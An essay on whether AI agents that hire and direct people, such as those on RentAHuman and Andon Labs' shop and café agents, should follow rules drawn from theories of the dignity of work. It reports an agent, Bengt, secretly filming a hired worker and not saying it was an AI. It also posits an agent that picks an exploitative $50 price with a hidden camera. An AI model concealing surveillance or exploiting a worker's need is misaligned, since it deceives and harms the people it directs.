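# Should AI agents that direct human labor respect constraints from theories of work's dignity?

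## AI agents that hire and direct people

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little step-by-step instruction. An agent asked why sales fell in March will query a database, read the result and choose what to look up next, until it has an answer or gives up. Since early 2026, agents have also been hiring people. Some post odd jobs on an online marketplace built for this purpose, and a few manage shops with human staff. The agent picks the worker, proposes the pay, gives the instructions and judges the result, on behalf of someone who may never speak to the worker.

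Many religious and philosophical traditions hold that the dignity of work limits how little hirers may pay workers, how closely they may watch them, and what they may conceal from them. These limits were meant for human hirers. Whether an AI agent should follow them depends partly on whether anyone can state them precisely enough for software to follow, and partly on what agents that hire and direct people do in practice.

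*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to the end of August, treats an AI agent as a configured system with four parts: the language model; the harness, which is the software around the model that holds its memory, tools, credentials and approval steps; the environment in which it acts; and the principal, the user or institution that delegates authority to it and on whose behalf it acts. Zhu and Cai distinguish all four from the people an agent affects, who may live with the consequences without having delegated anything, and argue that these people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. A hired worker fits this scheme awkwardly, because the worker has agreed to take part, unlike a passer-by, but has no say in the agent's goals.

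Commissioning labor means choosing a person for a task, setting the terms, instructing the person and accepting or rejecting the result. It does not require an employment contract. A householder commissions labor from a plumber without becoming the plumber's employer, and a temp agency employs people who take their daily instructions from someone else. So an AI agent can commission labor while a company remains the legal employer, or while there is no employer.

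Software that assists human managers is older and more familiar. Workday sells AI tools that screen job applicants, and hundreds of employers use them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, now before a federal court in California, the plaintiff alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes the core legal question as whether a vendor of screening software can itself be liable as an employment agency. A screening tool sorts applicants, but a human employer still defines the job, sets the pay and supervises the work. A commissioning agent takes over those steps too. The boundary is blurry in practice, since a tool that rejects thousands of people before any human sees their applications has more power than an agent that must ask permission for every hire. Some laws on automated management depend on whether a human makes the final decision.

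An alignment target is whatever should guide an AI system, such as its principal's instructions, people's preferences, or moral rules. A specification is a written statement of how the system should behave, which developers use to train and judge it. A constraint rules out an action whatever its benefits, whereas a cost is weighed against them. If an agent treats secretly filming a worker as a $10 cost, it will film when it expects to save $15 by doing so. An agent with a constraint against secret filming won't film, however much it would save.

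For software to follow a constraint, the constraint has to specify who is bound, when, what they must do or avoid, and what evidence would show a breach. "Treat workers with respect" specifies almost none of this. "An agent that will film a worker must say so in writing before the worker accepts the job" does much better, whether or not it is a good rule, because anyone can check the messages. Such a rule can also be enforced outside the specification. A harness can hold back a payment until a person approves it, and a marketplace can refuse postings below a certain price, however the developer trained the model.

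### Hiring through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened in February 2026. Y Combinator's profile of the startup, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three in San Francisco. In the profile, the company says that agents can write code and spend money but cannot pick up supplies, take photographs in a shop or record household chores for training robots, and that it can supply people who will. It has also tried out an AI-managed laundromat. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, describes the business as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An API endpoint is an address that one program calls to use another. Liteplo plainly means the phrase as a selling point, but it frankly describes what worries people who care about the dignity of workers. The company also says that it expects AI to create more human work.

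In early December 2026, RentAHuman reported more than 787,000 profiles and listed over 100 countries on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*. Each profile is a sign-up, so the total doesn't show how many of these people have ever had a job through the site.

Agents connect to the marketplace through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging outside tools into AI models. RentAHuman distributes a small program for this, and Pkg Stats' *RentAHuman MCP Server* carries the manual. Taken together with the steps on the home page, a hire goes like this:

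1. The agent opens an account with a name and an email address and receives a key at once, with no human operator involved. Or it asks for a pairing code, which a human operator types in on the site to link the two.
2. It searches for people by skill, name or maximum rate, and reads their profiles and reviews.
3. It posts a "bounty", the site's word for a task, with a description, the estimated hours, a fixed or hourly price and the number of people wanted, from one to 500. People apply, and the agent accepts or rejects them. It can also skip the applications and make an offer to one particular person, with a deadline and a list of what counts as finished.
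4. The money goes into escrow, where the site holds it until the job is over. Standard accounts get a link to a card checkout; enterprise accounts pay only once they have confirmed that the work is complete.
5. The worker does the job and sends back whatever proof the posting asked for, such as photographs. The hirer compares the proof with the task.
6. The hirer approves, and the site releases the money. With an offer to one particular person, silence counts as approval: in the manual's example the worker gets the money two days after the deadline if the agent does nothing. An agent that finds the work unsatisfactory can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator reviews it.

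A human may step in at several of these points, most obviously to pay at the card checkout. The home page lets customers choose a person themselves or have their agent make the match. Across these steps, the agent can fill in the price, the description and the standard of acceptable work. Any rule about the fair treatment of workers would have to cover these terms.

The best evidence on how people and programs used the site comes from its first two weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 bounties that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The site's server adds a prefix to each poster's identifier that shows how the poster logged in, so they could sort the bounties by channel. The ordinary web page accounted for 204 bounties, API keys for 52 and MCP for 47. The last two channels let a program deal directly with the site, and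 together they account for 99 bounties, or 32.7%.

Bounties posted through a programmatic channel may not come from an autonomous agent, because a person can write a short script that uses an API key or approve each step of an MCP session. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and look for further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, faster than anyone types. Some postings gave workers an address for submitting results that exists only on the poster's own computer, which is useless to a human reader but makes sense as the output of a program running on that machine. These signs are good evidence of automation but weaker evidence about who chose the goal, since a person may have started the program and told it what to get. Mehta and Deshkumar call their figure of one third a lower bound because a bot that drives a web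 browser looks just like a person in these data. However, launch-week curiosity may have raised the figure, since the programmatic share of new postings fell to 24.3% after the first few days.

Some of the programmatic jobs were ordinary errands. An account named "Clawdia" posted a job to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another system posted a job to phone a public library and report back in a set format. Other jobs, on every channel, were plainly dishonest, such as bulk orders for new email accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar's paper is mainly about those.

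The median price was $25 per worker, once they had set aside two joke postings of about a million dollars each, and 37.5% of bounties offered less than $10. That $25 is no hourly wage. Most bounties paid a fixed sum for a task, 13.5% paid by the hour, and the median mixes the two. A price of $10 might be generous for a photograph of the view from one's window and miserable for an afternoon's walk to a glacier. (There was a $10 bounty for glacier photographs.)

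Workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were dealing with a person, an agent or an automated pipeline. Each bounty has a field for the type of poster, and 300 of the 303 were marked "human", including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Two of the rest were marked "other" and one "founder". The marketplace does have a place to disclose that a poster is an agent, since the sample postings in the current manual fill in a field of the same name with "clawdbot", a kind of AI agent.

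They also could not count on being paid. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent in a screenshot, and heard nothing more. Of the 37 bounties that posters had marked complete, 35 showed no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters collect the work at the application stage, before they owe anybody money. That may be right, but one trial is weak evidence of how common this is, and a bounty would look the same if its poster had lost interest and closed it without receiving any work.

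### Andon Labs' gym, shop and café

The marketplace data cover postings but include very little about what happened to the people who answered them. The fullest record of that comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of small real businesses to see what goes wrong. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* quotes the company's stated mission, "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

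Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, had a computer, a phone and a camera, and the job of getting a gym assembled. It found a man online to do the work. When he came to the office, Bengt gave him instructions by phone, watched his progress through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon Labs called him afterwards, he had already worked out that Bengt was an AI because it sounded like a bot, and he thought it was funny. He said that booking was easy and payment was fast, and he had no complaints.

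This account comes from one man, and the people who questioned him had hired him. He was also more clearly good-humoured about the voice on the phone than about the camera. Still, the case is useful because Bengt paid very well but disclosed too little, so it would pass a rule about wages and fail one about disclosure. Andon Labs counted both failures to disclose as mistakes and said Bengt would disclose both next time. It also called for a constitution for AI employers, arguing that the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models left out that role.

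Luna, the second agent, runs a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the premises and gave Luna, which is built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a company card, internet access and the instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, hired the staff, and oversees the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported two full-time hires. A worker who spoke to Pirate Wires for *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) was a part-timer and one of three.

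In August, Luna became, as far as Andon Labs knows, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, drawing on an interview with the company by Katherine Li of Business Insider, that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, but the policy was no longer in its memory, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

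Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna itself went through the termination process and informed the employee. Pirate Wires agrees with Stan that it did not, and adds that Luna had recommended a conversation, which a human would have to hold. Barmann also relays that Luna quickly proposed a replacement, a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

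This case shows neglect by an AI boss and gives little support to the fear that such bosses will be harsh. A worker was late for months under a policy that nobody applied, customers found the door locked, and the dismissal came only when somebody outside prompted it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. The part-timer who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Petersson worries about later models, which he says developers are training to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

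Andon Labs employs everyone who works in the shop, guarantees their pay and gives them the full protection of employment law, so legally none of this is Luna's doing. When the shop opened, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and, as Lichtenberg notes, added "For now." In June, Petersson told a business audience that the company's agents ran real businesses without a single human decision-maker, but several human decision-makers were involved in the dismissal in August.

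The third agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Lichtenberg writes that the café's lead agent posted a barista job, screened the résumés, held phone interviews and made the offer, all without human involvement. Petersson says the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, which is some evidence that an agent can run a workplace within ordinary employment law. Lichtenberg names the legal employer only for the San Francisco shop, so the Stockholm baristas may have a different arrangement.

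The baristas do seem able to laugh at Mona, their AI boss. In its first weeks Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display such purchases to customers. The café is doing badly as a business. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

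All three are experiments, and Andon Labs' reputation depends on how it treats these people. It can afford to pay ten times the minimum wage for a gym and to keep open a café that sells almost nothing. A shopkeeper using an agent on a tight budget could not afford to do the same.

### The shelving job

In a hypothetical case, a shop owner tells an agent to get shelves built cheaply by Friday. The shelves are worth $200 to the owner, and the customary local price for the job is $120. The agent finds a competent worker who is short of money and would accept $50. The agent would have to decide how much to offer.

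The shop also has a camera. If the agent secretly uses it to check the work, the owner saves $15. The worker would want $10 more if told about the checks.

With the camera off, any price between $50 and $200 leaves both sides better off than no deal, measured by what each would pay or accept. The owner's gain is $200 minus the price, plus $15 if the camera is on. The worker's gain is the price minus $50, minus another $10 if the camera is on.

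| Terms | Owner's gain | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $120, no camera | $80 | $70 |
| $120, secret camera | $95 | $60 |
| $130, camera disclosed | $85 | $70 |
| $50, no camera | $150 | $0 |
| $50, secret camera | $165 | –$10 |
| $60, camera disclosed | $155 | $0 |

The two gains add up to $150 without the camera and $155 with it, whatever the price. By this measure, the checks add $5, and keeping them secret adds nothing to the total. Secrecy moves $10 from the worker to the owner. At a price of $50, it also leads the worker to accept an offer they would otherwise have refused, because a worker who knew about the camera would not take the job for less than $60.

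The table counts being filmed as a $10 cost to the worker, even if the worker never finds out. Some people would deny that there is a cost in that case and would put the worker's gain in the fifth row at zero. The table also doesn't show that the worker's $50 figure is so low because the worker needs the money.

The owner's instruction doesn't settle any of this. The owner's only guidance on price was "cheaply", and the owner didn't mention the worker. An agent seeking the most profitable terms for its principal would choose $50 and a secret camera, though nobody had asked for either. The owner could have ruled those terms out if they had thought of it, and so could the company that wrote the model's specification, the marketplace, or a legislature. The worker can refuse only the terms that the agent discloses. This leaves open which terms the agent may offer and who decides.

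## What it means to say that work has dignity

Someone who dislikes the offer of $50 and a secret camera might say that it violates the dignity of work. People use that phrase to make two different claims. The first is that every person has a standing that others must respect, and keeps it while putting up shelves. The second is that putting up shelves is valuable or ennobling in itself, whatever it pays and however the shelves turn out. Only the first claim, which is about the worker rather than the work, obviously concerns how a hirer should behave.

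### The dignity of the worker and the dignity of work

A person can believe that workers have dignity without believing that their work does. For example, someone may think that unblocking sewers is a miserable job that machines should take over as soon as possible, and also that nobody may cheat or humiliate the people who do it now.

Believing in the dignity of work without the equal standing of workers is less familiar today, but it has a long history. Michael Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, draws an example from Pope Leo XIII, whose encyclical of 1891 established the "dignity of labour" in Catholic teaching. In an earlier encyclical, Leo had written that God appointed orders in society "differing in dignity, rights, and power", and in another that a wife's obedience to her husband should lack neither honor nor dignity. Rosen points out that the dignity here belongs to the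 obedience, and that the wife remains subordinate. A master who thought this way could sincerely honor a servant's labor and still regard the servant as an inferior. (The Church later accepted equality of status, as Rosen also says.)

Many writers attribute dignity to both work and workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* discusses two Black American thinkers, Booker T. Washington and Martin Luther King, Jr. Washington wrote that tilling a field has as much dignity as writing a poem, but both men also invoked dignity to condemn slavery and exploitative labor. These views are consistent if field labor deserves as much esteem as poetry and the slaveholder wrongs the person doing it. They can seem contradictory when both are read as claims about the work, because all work would then have dignity and some work would lack it.

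Pugh (2012), in *The Social Meanings of Dignity at Work*, describes a common picture in which dignity comes from skill and from being able to point to something one has made. In this picture, dignity comes from within, much like pride, and other people have little influence on it. A carpenter would get dignity from a well-made shelf whether the pay was $50 or $120, and whether the camera was on or off. This may be a good account of why people like making things, but it is a weak basis for duties because it leaves the hirer little to do.

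The International Labour Organization's term "decent work" describes the conditions of a job and is easy to confuse with the dignity of work. As Vigo Serralvo (2021) presents the organization's view, work done without respect for basic labor rights does not count as decent. Pablo Gilabert, in *Dignity at Work*, sorts the rights that secure decent work into rights to get work, including free choice of job; rights to decent conditions, such as adequate pay, safety and rest; and rights to form unions and strike. Vigo Serralvo wants to rethink the organization's slogan, arguing that work's dignity comes from its personal character and its service to others, and so doesn't depend on conditions. On this view, a man who sorts scrap for starvation wages does dignified work under indecent conditions. The view is consistent, but it would not excuse his employer for those conditions.

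Meaningful work offers the worker something besides pay and safety. Philosophers disagree on whether its meaning depends on how the worker feels, on the qualities of the job, or on both. A night guard with good wages and short shifts may have decent work that means nothing to him, while a nurse on an understaffed ward may have meaningful work under poor conditions. In *Dignity and Meaningful Work*, Bowie (2019) argues that dignity justifies an obligation to provide meaningful work, because people experience themselves as dignified through it. This obligation suits an employer who designs careers better than it suits a shopkeeper who needs shelves put up by Friday. But some accounts of meaningful work stress room for independent judgment, and an AI agent can give a worker more or less of that even in a job that lasts one evening. For example, it can specify only where the shelves should go,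 or it can dictate the placement of every screw over the phone.

### Status and condition

Gilabert further divides the dignity of the worker into status-dignity and condition-dignity. Status-dignity is the standing that makes others owe a person respect and concern. What they owe is set out in what Gilabert calls dignitarian norms, of which human rights are the main example. Condition-dignity is the situation in which people follow those norms. A slave lacks condition-dignity but has full status-dignity, which is why the slave may resist and the owner must stop enslaving them.

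So the worker in the shelving case has status-dignity before the agent finds them, and no price or camera can remove it. In these terms, people who say that a job robbed someone of dignity can only mean that somebody broke a norm that the person's status calls for. The distinction doesn't show which norms those are, so it leaves open whether a price of $50 breaks one.

Philosophers also disagree about what the status consists in. Gilabert bases it on valuable human capacities, such as reason, conscience and the ability to act in solidarity with others. Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, starts from law and from the older sense of dignity as the rank of a king, bishop or judge. He argues that human dignity is a high rank of this kind that now belongs to everyone equally. *Dignity in ‘the streets’*, a comment on a later book by Gilabert, welcomes the distinction between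 status and condition but asks whether Gilabert has moved too far from everyday speech, in which dignity is a measure of social standing. This matters for hired work because someone who turns down a job as beneath them is usually talking about how other people will see it, and a hirer can offer such a job without treating anybody as less than equal.

### From dignity to duties

The case for binding AI agents by constraints from the dignity of work comes down to an argument with four premises:

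1. Working engages a person's dignity.
2. Whoever commissions work therefore has duties to the person who does it.
3. Some of these duties are specifiable, meaning that someone can state them precisely enough for software to follow.
4. They still apply when an AI agent does the commissioning.

A reader could reject the argument at any premise. One could accept premises 1 and 2 but hold that duties to workers always need a human supervisor's judgment. Another could accept the first three but insist that software cannot owe anybody anything.

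The "therefore" in premise 2 fails if premise 1 only means that work is intrinsically valuable. Waldron argues that we should promote, protect or treasure what has value, whereas we should respect a person who has a status. If only the value of work mattered, an agent that posted a thousand jobs at $50 would serve that value better than one that posted ten at $120, and RentAHuman's expectation that AI will create more human work would fully answer its critics. But it would not follow that the agent owes anything to the people who take those thousand jobs.

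Moving from the value of work to the interests of workers helps, but not enough. Gilabert lists five interests that work can serve: getting the goods one needs to live, developing one's abilities, being with other people, contributing to their well-being, and keeping one's self-esteem and self-respect. The worker's interests would plainly do better at $120 than at $50. They would do better still at $200, and it doesn't follow that the owner must pay that. Gilabert calls this a "logical gap between interests and rights" and fills it with what he calls the Bridge Principle. The capacities that give people their dignity also give them an interest in keeping, developing and using those capacities. To respect people's status is partly to support that interest. So every agent who can affect it owes them support, as far as this is feasible and reasonable. (Gilabert has in mind people, companies,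 states and international bodies; software doesn't come up.)

The principle fills the gap, but it binds many people besides hirers. A rich neighbor who has never met the worker could also hand over $70 and affect the same interests. Premise 2 needs to single out the person who commissions the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on work observes that people who work are typically "guided by the wills of others", because they aim to produce things that others can enjoy. A hired worker is guided in a stronger sense, because for the length of the job someone else decides what the worker should make, checks progress and judges whether the result is good enough. A suitable bridging premise would be that *anyone who directs another person's activity must respect that person's status in the way they direct it*. Premise 1 then means that people who work for others let someone else control part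 of their conduct but keep their full standing. On this reading, it leads to duties for hirers without requiring a view on whether work is noble.

These duties most clearly cover instructing, watching and judging. They are harder to apply to pay, because setting a price isn't a way of directing anyone. Gilabert argues for adequate pay on the grounds that people who cannot feed themselves cannot do much with their capacities, but one evening's job doesn't determine whether someone can make a living. Gilabert's account of exploitation fits better, because it defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone's weaker position, which can happen in a single encounter. In one of Gilabert's examples, a sailor with plenty of food stops at an island and gets a starving inhabitant to do strenuous repairs on a ship in return for some of it. The shelving job is a milder version. The worker is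 short of money, and the owner could pay $120 and still come out $80 ahead. Gilabert deliberately leaves open what a fair share would be, however, so the theory explains what might be wrong with paying $50 but not how much the owner should pay instead.

### The test for a specifiable constraint

A duty may be real but useless as an instruction, so a rule should be judged by whether it specifies who must do what, when, and on what evidence. Rosen gives a reason to require this. Drivers respect a speed limit by staying under it, which they cannot do without knowing the limit. If respecting dignity works the same way, people need to know what it requires before they can respect it.

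Here is the test applied to three rules. The second comes from Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Waldron cites as a rule that protects human dignity.

| | "Treat workers with dignity" | Pay that ensures "an existence worthy of human dignity" | "Tell workers that you are filming them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Presumably everyone | Unclear: all workers hold the right, but the article doesn't name who must pay | Whoever uses the camera |
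| When? | Always | Over months or years of work | Before the worker accepts the job |
| What? | Unclear | Pay enough to support a family in dignity | State in writing that a camera will record the work |
| What evidence? | None that two honest observers would have to agree on | A household's income and costs, but no single payment | Footage of the worker, and no earlier message about it |

An agent told to "treat workers with dignity" cannot tell from that instruction whether to pay $50 or $120, and a reviewer cannot use it to show that the agent chose wrongly. The rule about pay is more useful because a government can turn it into a minimum wage. But an agent that hires someone once cannot tell from the rule how much of the cost of a worthy existence it should cover.

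The filming rule passes, but only with the details in the table. Without them, it doesn't say when the worker must be told, so Bengt, the agent that hired a man to assemble a gym, could have obeyed it by mentioning the camera as the man left. The deadline matters because a worker who learns of the camera on arrival has already made the trip. The rule also covers only cameras, so an agent could track the worker's phone without breaking the rule. To prevent that, the specification would need a second rule or a broader word than "filming". The phrase "whoever uses the camera" is clear for a human supervisor, but with an AI agent it might mean the agent, the shop owner or the company that trained the model.

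A rule can pass the test and still be a bad rule, because passing only shows that the rule is clear. For example, "Never offer a worker more than $50" passes. Clear rules also don't cover everything that dignity involves. Waldron compares dignity to the status of a judge, which the law protects with specific rules against contempt of court and, in Poland, with a constitutional guarantee of suitable pay. There is more to being a judge than having those protections. Similarly, an agent could follow every rule we can specify about workers and still treat one of them badly in a way that nobody had thought to write down.

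### Whether dignity is an empty word

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin would object to premise 1. In a 2003 editorial, *Dignity Is a Useless Concept*, she argued that in medical ethics the word means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. The psychologist Steven Pinker also criticized the concept in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, his 2008 New Republic review of a volume from President George W. Bush's bioethics council. Both were writing about medicine, where the disputes concerned issues like stem-cell research rather than wages. But if they are right about the word, we could replace "dignity" with "autonomy" in all four premises without losing any meaning.

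Pinker argues that the council's writers contradict themselves by saying both that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can take dignity away. Gilabert's distinction between dignity as a status and dignity as a condition answers this, since a slave keeps the status but lacks the condition. Waldron draws the same distinction for liberty, noting that a man whose captors hold him by mistake can be legally free and in chains at the same time. The distinction removes the contradiction but doesn't show that the idea of dignity adds anything.

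Pinker also argues that dignity can hardly be sacred, because people trade it away all the time, as when they climb out of a small car or have a colonoscopy for the sake of their health. These examples rely on only one of the word's meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* distinguishes poise, integrity, social rank, and the worth or status that all humans share. A colonoscopy patient gives up some poise for half an hour but keeps their equal standing, which is why the doctor must ask permission and shut the door. A worker who agrees to be filmed for an extra $10 makes a similar trade. The disclosure rule leaves the worker free to make that trade and only stops the agent from making it on the worker's behalf.

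His complaint that dignity varies with time and place is stronger, at least against rules about manners. In replying to Waldron's lecture, Rosen calls Waldron "Jeremy" throughout. Rosen remarks that this would be unacceptable in many other democratic cultures, and that superiors once used first names for their inferiors. An agent on a marketplace that lists over 100 countries can hardly follow one rule about forms of address. A rule about hidden cameras should hold in more places, though how much people mind a camera surely varies too.

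The remaining charge, redundancy, is Macklin's real point. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the responses to the editorial, finds that some of them misconstrued the claim and argued against strawmen. Waldron's direct reply doesn't help much either. He says that Pinker and Macklin are annoyed by Catholic opposition to research they support and take little interest in what else dignity might mean. That may be so, but it doesn't show that Macklin's claim is wrong.

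Rosen's better answer is that degradation, insult and contempt do a particular kind of harm because they express a refusal to recognize someone's standing. Protecting people from that harm gives dignity a meaning of its own, beyond its rhetorical use in presenting a list of rights. Suppose the agent pays $120, leaves the camera off, accepts the shelves and tells the worker that a trained ape would have hung them straighter. The worker chose freely and got everything in the agreement, but the agent has still done something wrong by insulting them.

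Pinker grants that nobody could object to dignity once it is "precisely specified", as when a hospital stops using gowns that open at the back, but he says that this amounts to treating people as they wish, which is autonomy again. However, the worker also wishes for $200, and nobody thinks that autonomy entitles them to it. We still need to explain why other people must honor the wish not to hear insults but not the wish for $200. Equal standing is a good candidate for that explanation.

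Dignity and autonomy also differ over what people knowingly accept. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* replies to Macklin that if respecting dignity only meant respecting autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate it, a conclusion that only some libertarians would accept. In the shelving case, autonomy is enough to condemn the secret camera, because the worker agrees to the job without knowing about it. But anyone who thinks it is wrong to openly offer as little as $50 to somebody who needs the money must appeal to something more than autonomy.

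Rosen's version of dignity may not support the complaint about price, since a low offer need not be an insult. Rosen also says that harms of expression cannot be the most serious ones, and concludes that dignity in this sense cannot be the foundation of all human rights. The complaint has to rest on something like Gilabert's wider account, which requires positive support as well as respectful treatment, and is easier to reject because it requires more. The complaint is also open to Pinker's remaining worry that appeals to dignity let third parties overrule choices people make willingly. If the shelves were worth only $100 to the owner, a rule against paying less than $120 would leave the worker with no job.

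Despite these criticisms, Premise 1 is strong where the hirer deceives or demeans the worker, although autonomy would explain what is wrong with deception as well as dignity does. When applied to pay, the premise depends on a contested theory.

### The praise of work as ideology

Bertrand Russell's *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) argues that the rich have preached the dignity of labor for thousands of years to keep the poor contented, "while taking care themselves to remain undignified in this respect". Russell divides work into two kinds, moving matter around near the earth's surface and telling other people to do so, and says the second is more pleasant and better paid. For most of history, he says, rulers took whatever peasants produced beyond bare necessities. They used force at first, but later found it cheaper to persuade people that hard work was a duty, even when part of it kept somebody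 else in idleness. Russell saw the same teaching in the Soviet Union, where the state honored manual workers above everyone else but still asked them for long hours and obedience.

Russell thinks this belief does practical damage. Suppose an invention lets pin makers produce twice as many pins in a day, and the world already has all the pins it needs. They could all work four hours instead of eight. But because people regard work as a virtue, half the pin makers keep working eight hours and the other half lose their jobs. The encyclopedia's entry on work cites a more recent writer, Kathi Weeks (2011), for the view that modern societies should stop treating work as a given.

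Russell's essay offers little evidence about workers. He reports that he has never heard working men say that manual labor fulfills them, and he quotes a duchess who thought the poor should not have holidays. The encyclopedia's entry, by contrast, cites studies in which long unemployment damages people's mental and physical health, and takes this as a sign that work matters to many people beyond the paycheck. The studies are evidence that losing a job harms people beyond the lost income, but they are weaker evidence that work is good in itself, because in societies that expect every adult to have a job, people without one may suffer because of that expectation.

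If Russell is right, we have reason to doubt the claim that work ennobles people, especially when it comes from those who profit by the work. His argument does not count against the dignity of the worker, and he relies on something like that dignity when he calls it unjust for anyone to consume more than they produce and objects that wage-earners must overwork or starve. If workers had no claim on anyone's respect, it would not be wrong to keep them quiet with flattery.

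Gilabert, who defends labor rights on the basis of dignity, shares the suspicion. Most people like to feel useful, and Gilabert warns that others can exploit this to get them to accept jobs that violate their rights. An agent could easily do this. It might offer $50 instead of $70 and make up the difference with remarks, possibly all true, about craftsmanship and the chance to help a much-loved local shop.

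The critique does count against Bowie's obligation to provide meaningful work, or at least against giving it priority. Russell thought that people get their happiness from leisure and should have more of it. A worker who is paid more for the same shelves can make a living in fewer hours. Someone who agreed with Russell would want the agent to offer $120, and would not much care whether the worker enjoyed the job.

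## Rules for hirers in Catholic, Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist thought

Religious teachers have praised work for longer than anyone else, so Russell's suspicion applies to them first. But they also told hirers what they owed their workers, in some cases including the hour by which wages were due. A few of these rules are precise enough for an AI agent to follow as written. Others need a number that somebody else must supply, and some are advice to governments.

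### The just wage and the indirect employer

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), a papal letter on Church teaching, Leo XIII argues that a wage must be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", even if the worker freely agrees to less. He rejects the argument that free consent sets wages, so an employer who pays the agreed sum has done everything that justice requires. That argument would excuse the $50 offer. Leo XIII reasons that if labor were only personal, workers could accept any wage, or none, because their strength belongs to them. But labor is also necessary, because the poor have no other way to get what they need to live. He holds that everyone has a duty to stay alive and so a right to the means of doing so, which for the poor amounts to a right to a wage they can live on. Workers who accept harsher terms "through necessity or fear of a worse evil" are, he says, victims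 of force.

Defenders of free consent reply that an offer that leaves the worker better off than no offer cannot be force. Even a reader who sides with Leo XIII may wonder why the employer, rather than a rich neighbor, must supply the living. Leo has an answer, which Gilabert's Bridge Principle lacked. Giving to the poor is normally a duty of charity, which the law does not enforce. But to "gather one's profit out of the need of another", he says, is condemned by all laws, human and divine. The shop owner who pays $50 for a $120 job gains $70 from the worker's poverty, while the neighbor gains nothing from it.

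This gives hirers two rules, a wage floor and a ban on profiting from another person's need. To apply the floor to a single evening's work, an agent would have to convert the cost of living into an hourly rate. Suppose the shelves take four hours and a frugal person in the town needs to earn $160 in an eight-hour day, so the floor is $20 an hour, or $80 for the job. But people who live on odd jobs spend much of their time looking for the next one. If half of their working hours are unpaid, they need $40 an hour, and the floor for the shelves rises to $160, well above the customary price. The encyclical gives no method for choosing between these figures. Leo XIII recommended leaving such questions to boards or associations, with the state as a backstop, because circumstances differ so much from place to place. An agent could easily follow a rate that such a board published, but without one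 the rule fails the test on what the hirer must pay.

The ban on profiting from need looks even vaguer when applied to human hirers, because nobody can see why they made a low offer. For agents, it could be written as "An agent must not lower its offer on learning that a worker needs the money." An auditor can check this by running the same job twice, once with a worker who mentions overdue rent and once with a worker who doesn't, and comparing the offers. The rule would not stop an agent from offering everyone the same low price, such as $50.

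Some of the encyclical's other duties are less promising as rules for an agent. Leo XIII holds that every labor agreement includes a condition, stated or not, that the worker gets proper rest, but how much depends on the job, the season and the worker's health. He also forbids work unsuited to the worker's sex, and considers women naturally fitted for work at home. An agent could turn women away from heavy jobs more easily than it could work out a just wage, but doing so would be illegal in many countries. Anyone who takes rules from this text therefore has to choose among them for reasons other than clarity.

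John Paul II, in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), shifted the emphasis from the wage to the person. In his account, work has an objective side, which includes what people make and the technology they use, and a subjective side, which is the person who plans, decides and acts. The dignity of work comes mainly from the dignity of the person doing it. Hanging shelves and designing the shop may differ in objective value, but it matters more that a person does each of them. John Paul II also sees dignity in work itself, because he thinks that work, even hard work, helps people become "more a human being".

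John Paul II concludes that employers must not treat workers as instruments of production. Liteplo's description of people as API endpoints is a fair example of such treatment. As a rule for software, however, this is little more useful than "treat workers with dignity". John Paul II describes how the wrong feels to a worker, who seems to be a cog in a machine that someone else moves from above, but an agent needs a rule that identifies which of its instructions would have that effect.

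He asks for higher pay than Leo XIII's minimum. A just wage should let an adult with a family support it and give it some security. But family allowances or grants to mothers may supply part of that, so nobody can calculate the hirer's share without knowing what the state provides. He also calls the just wage the key means of checking whether a whole economic system is just. An agent can't use that standard to price a set of shelves, because it is meant for judging a country.

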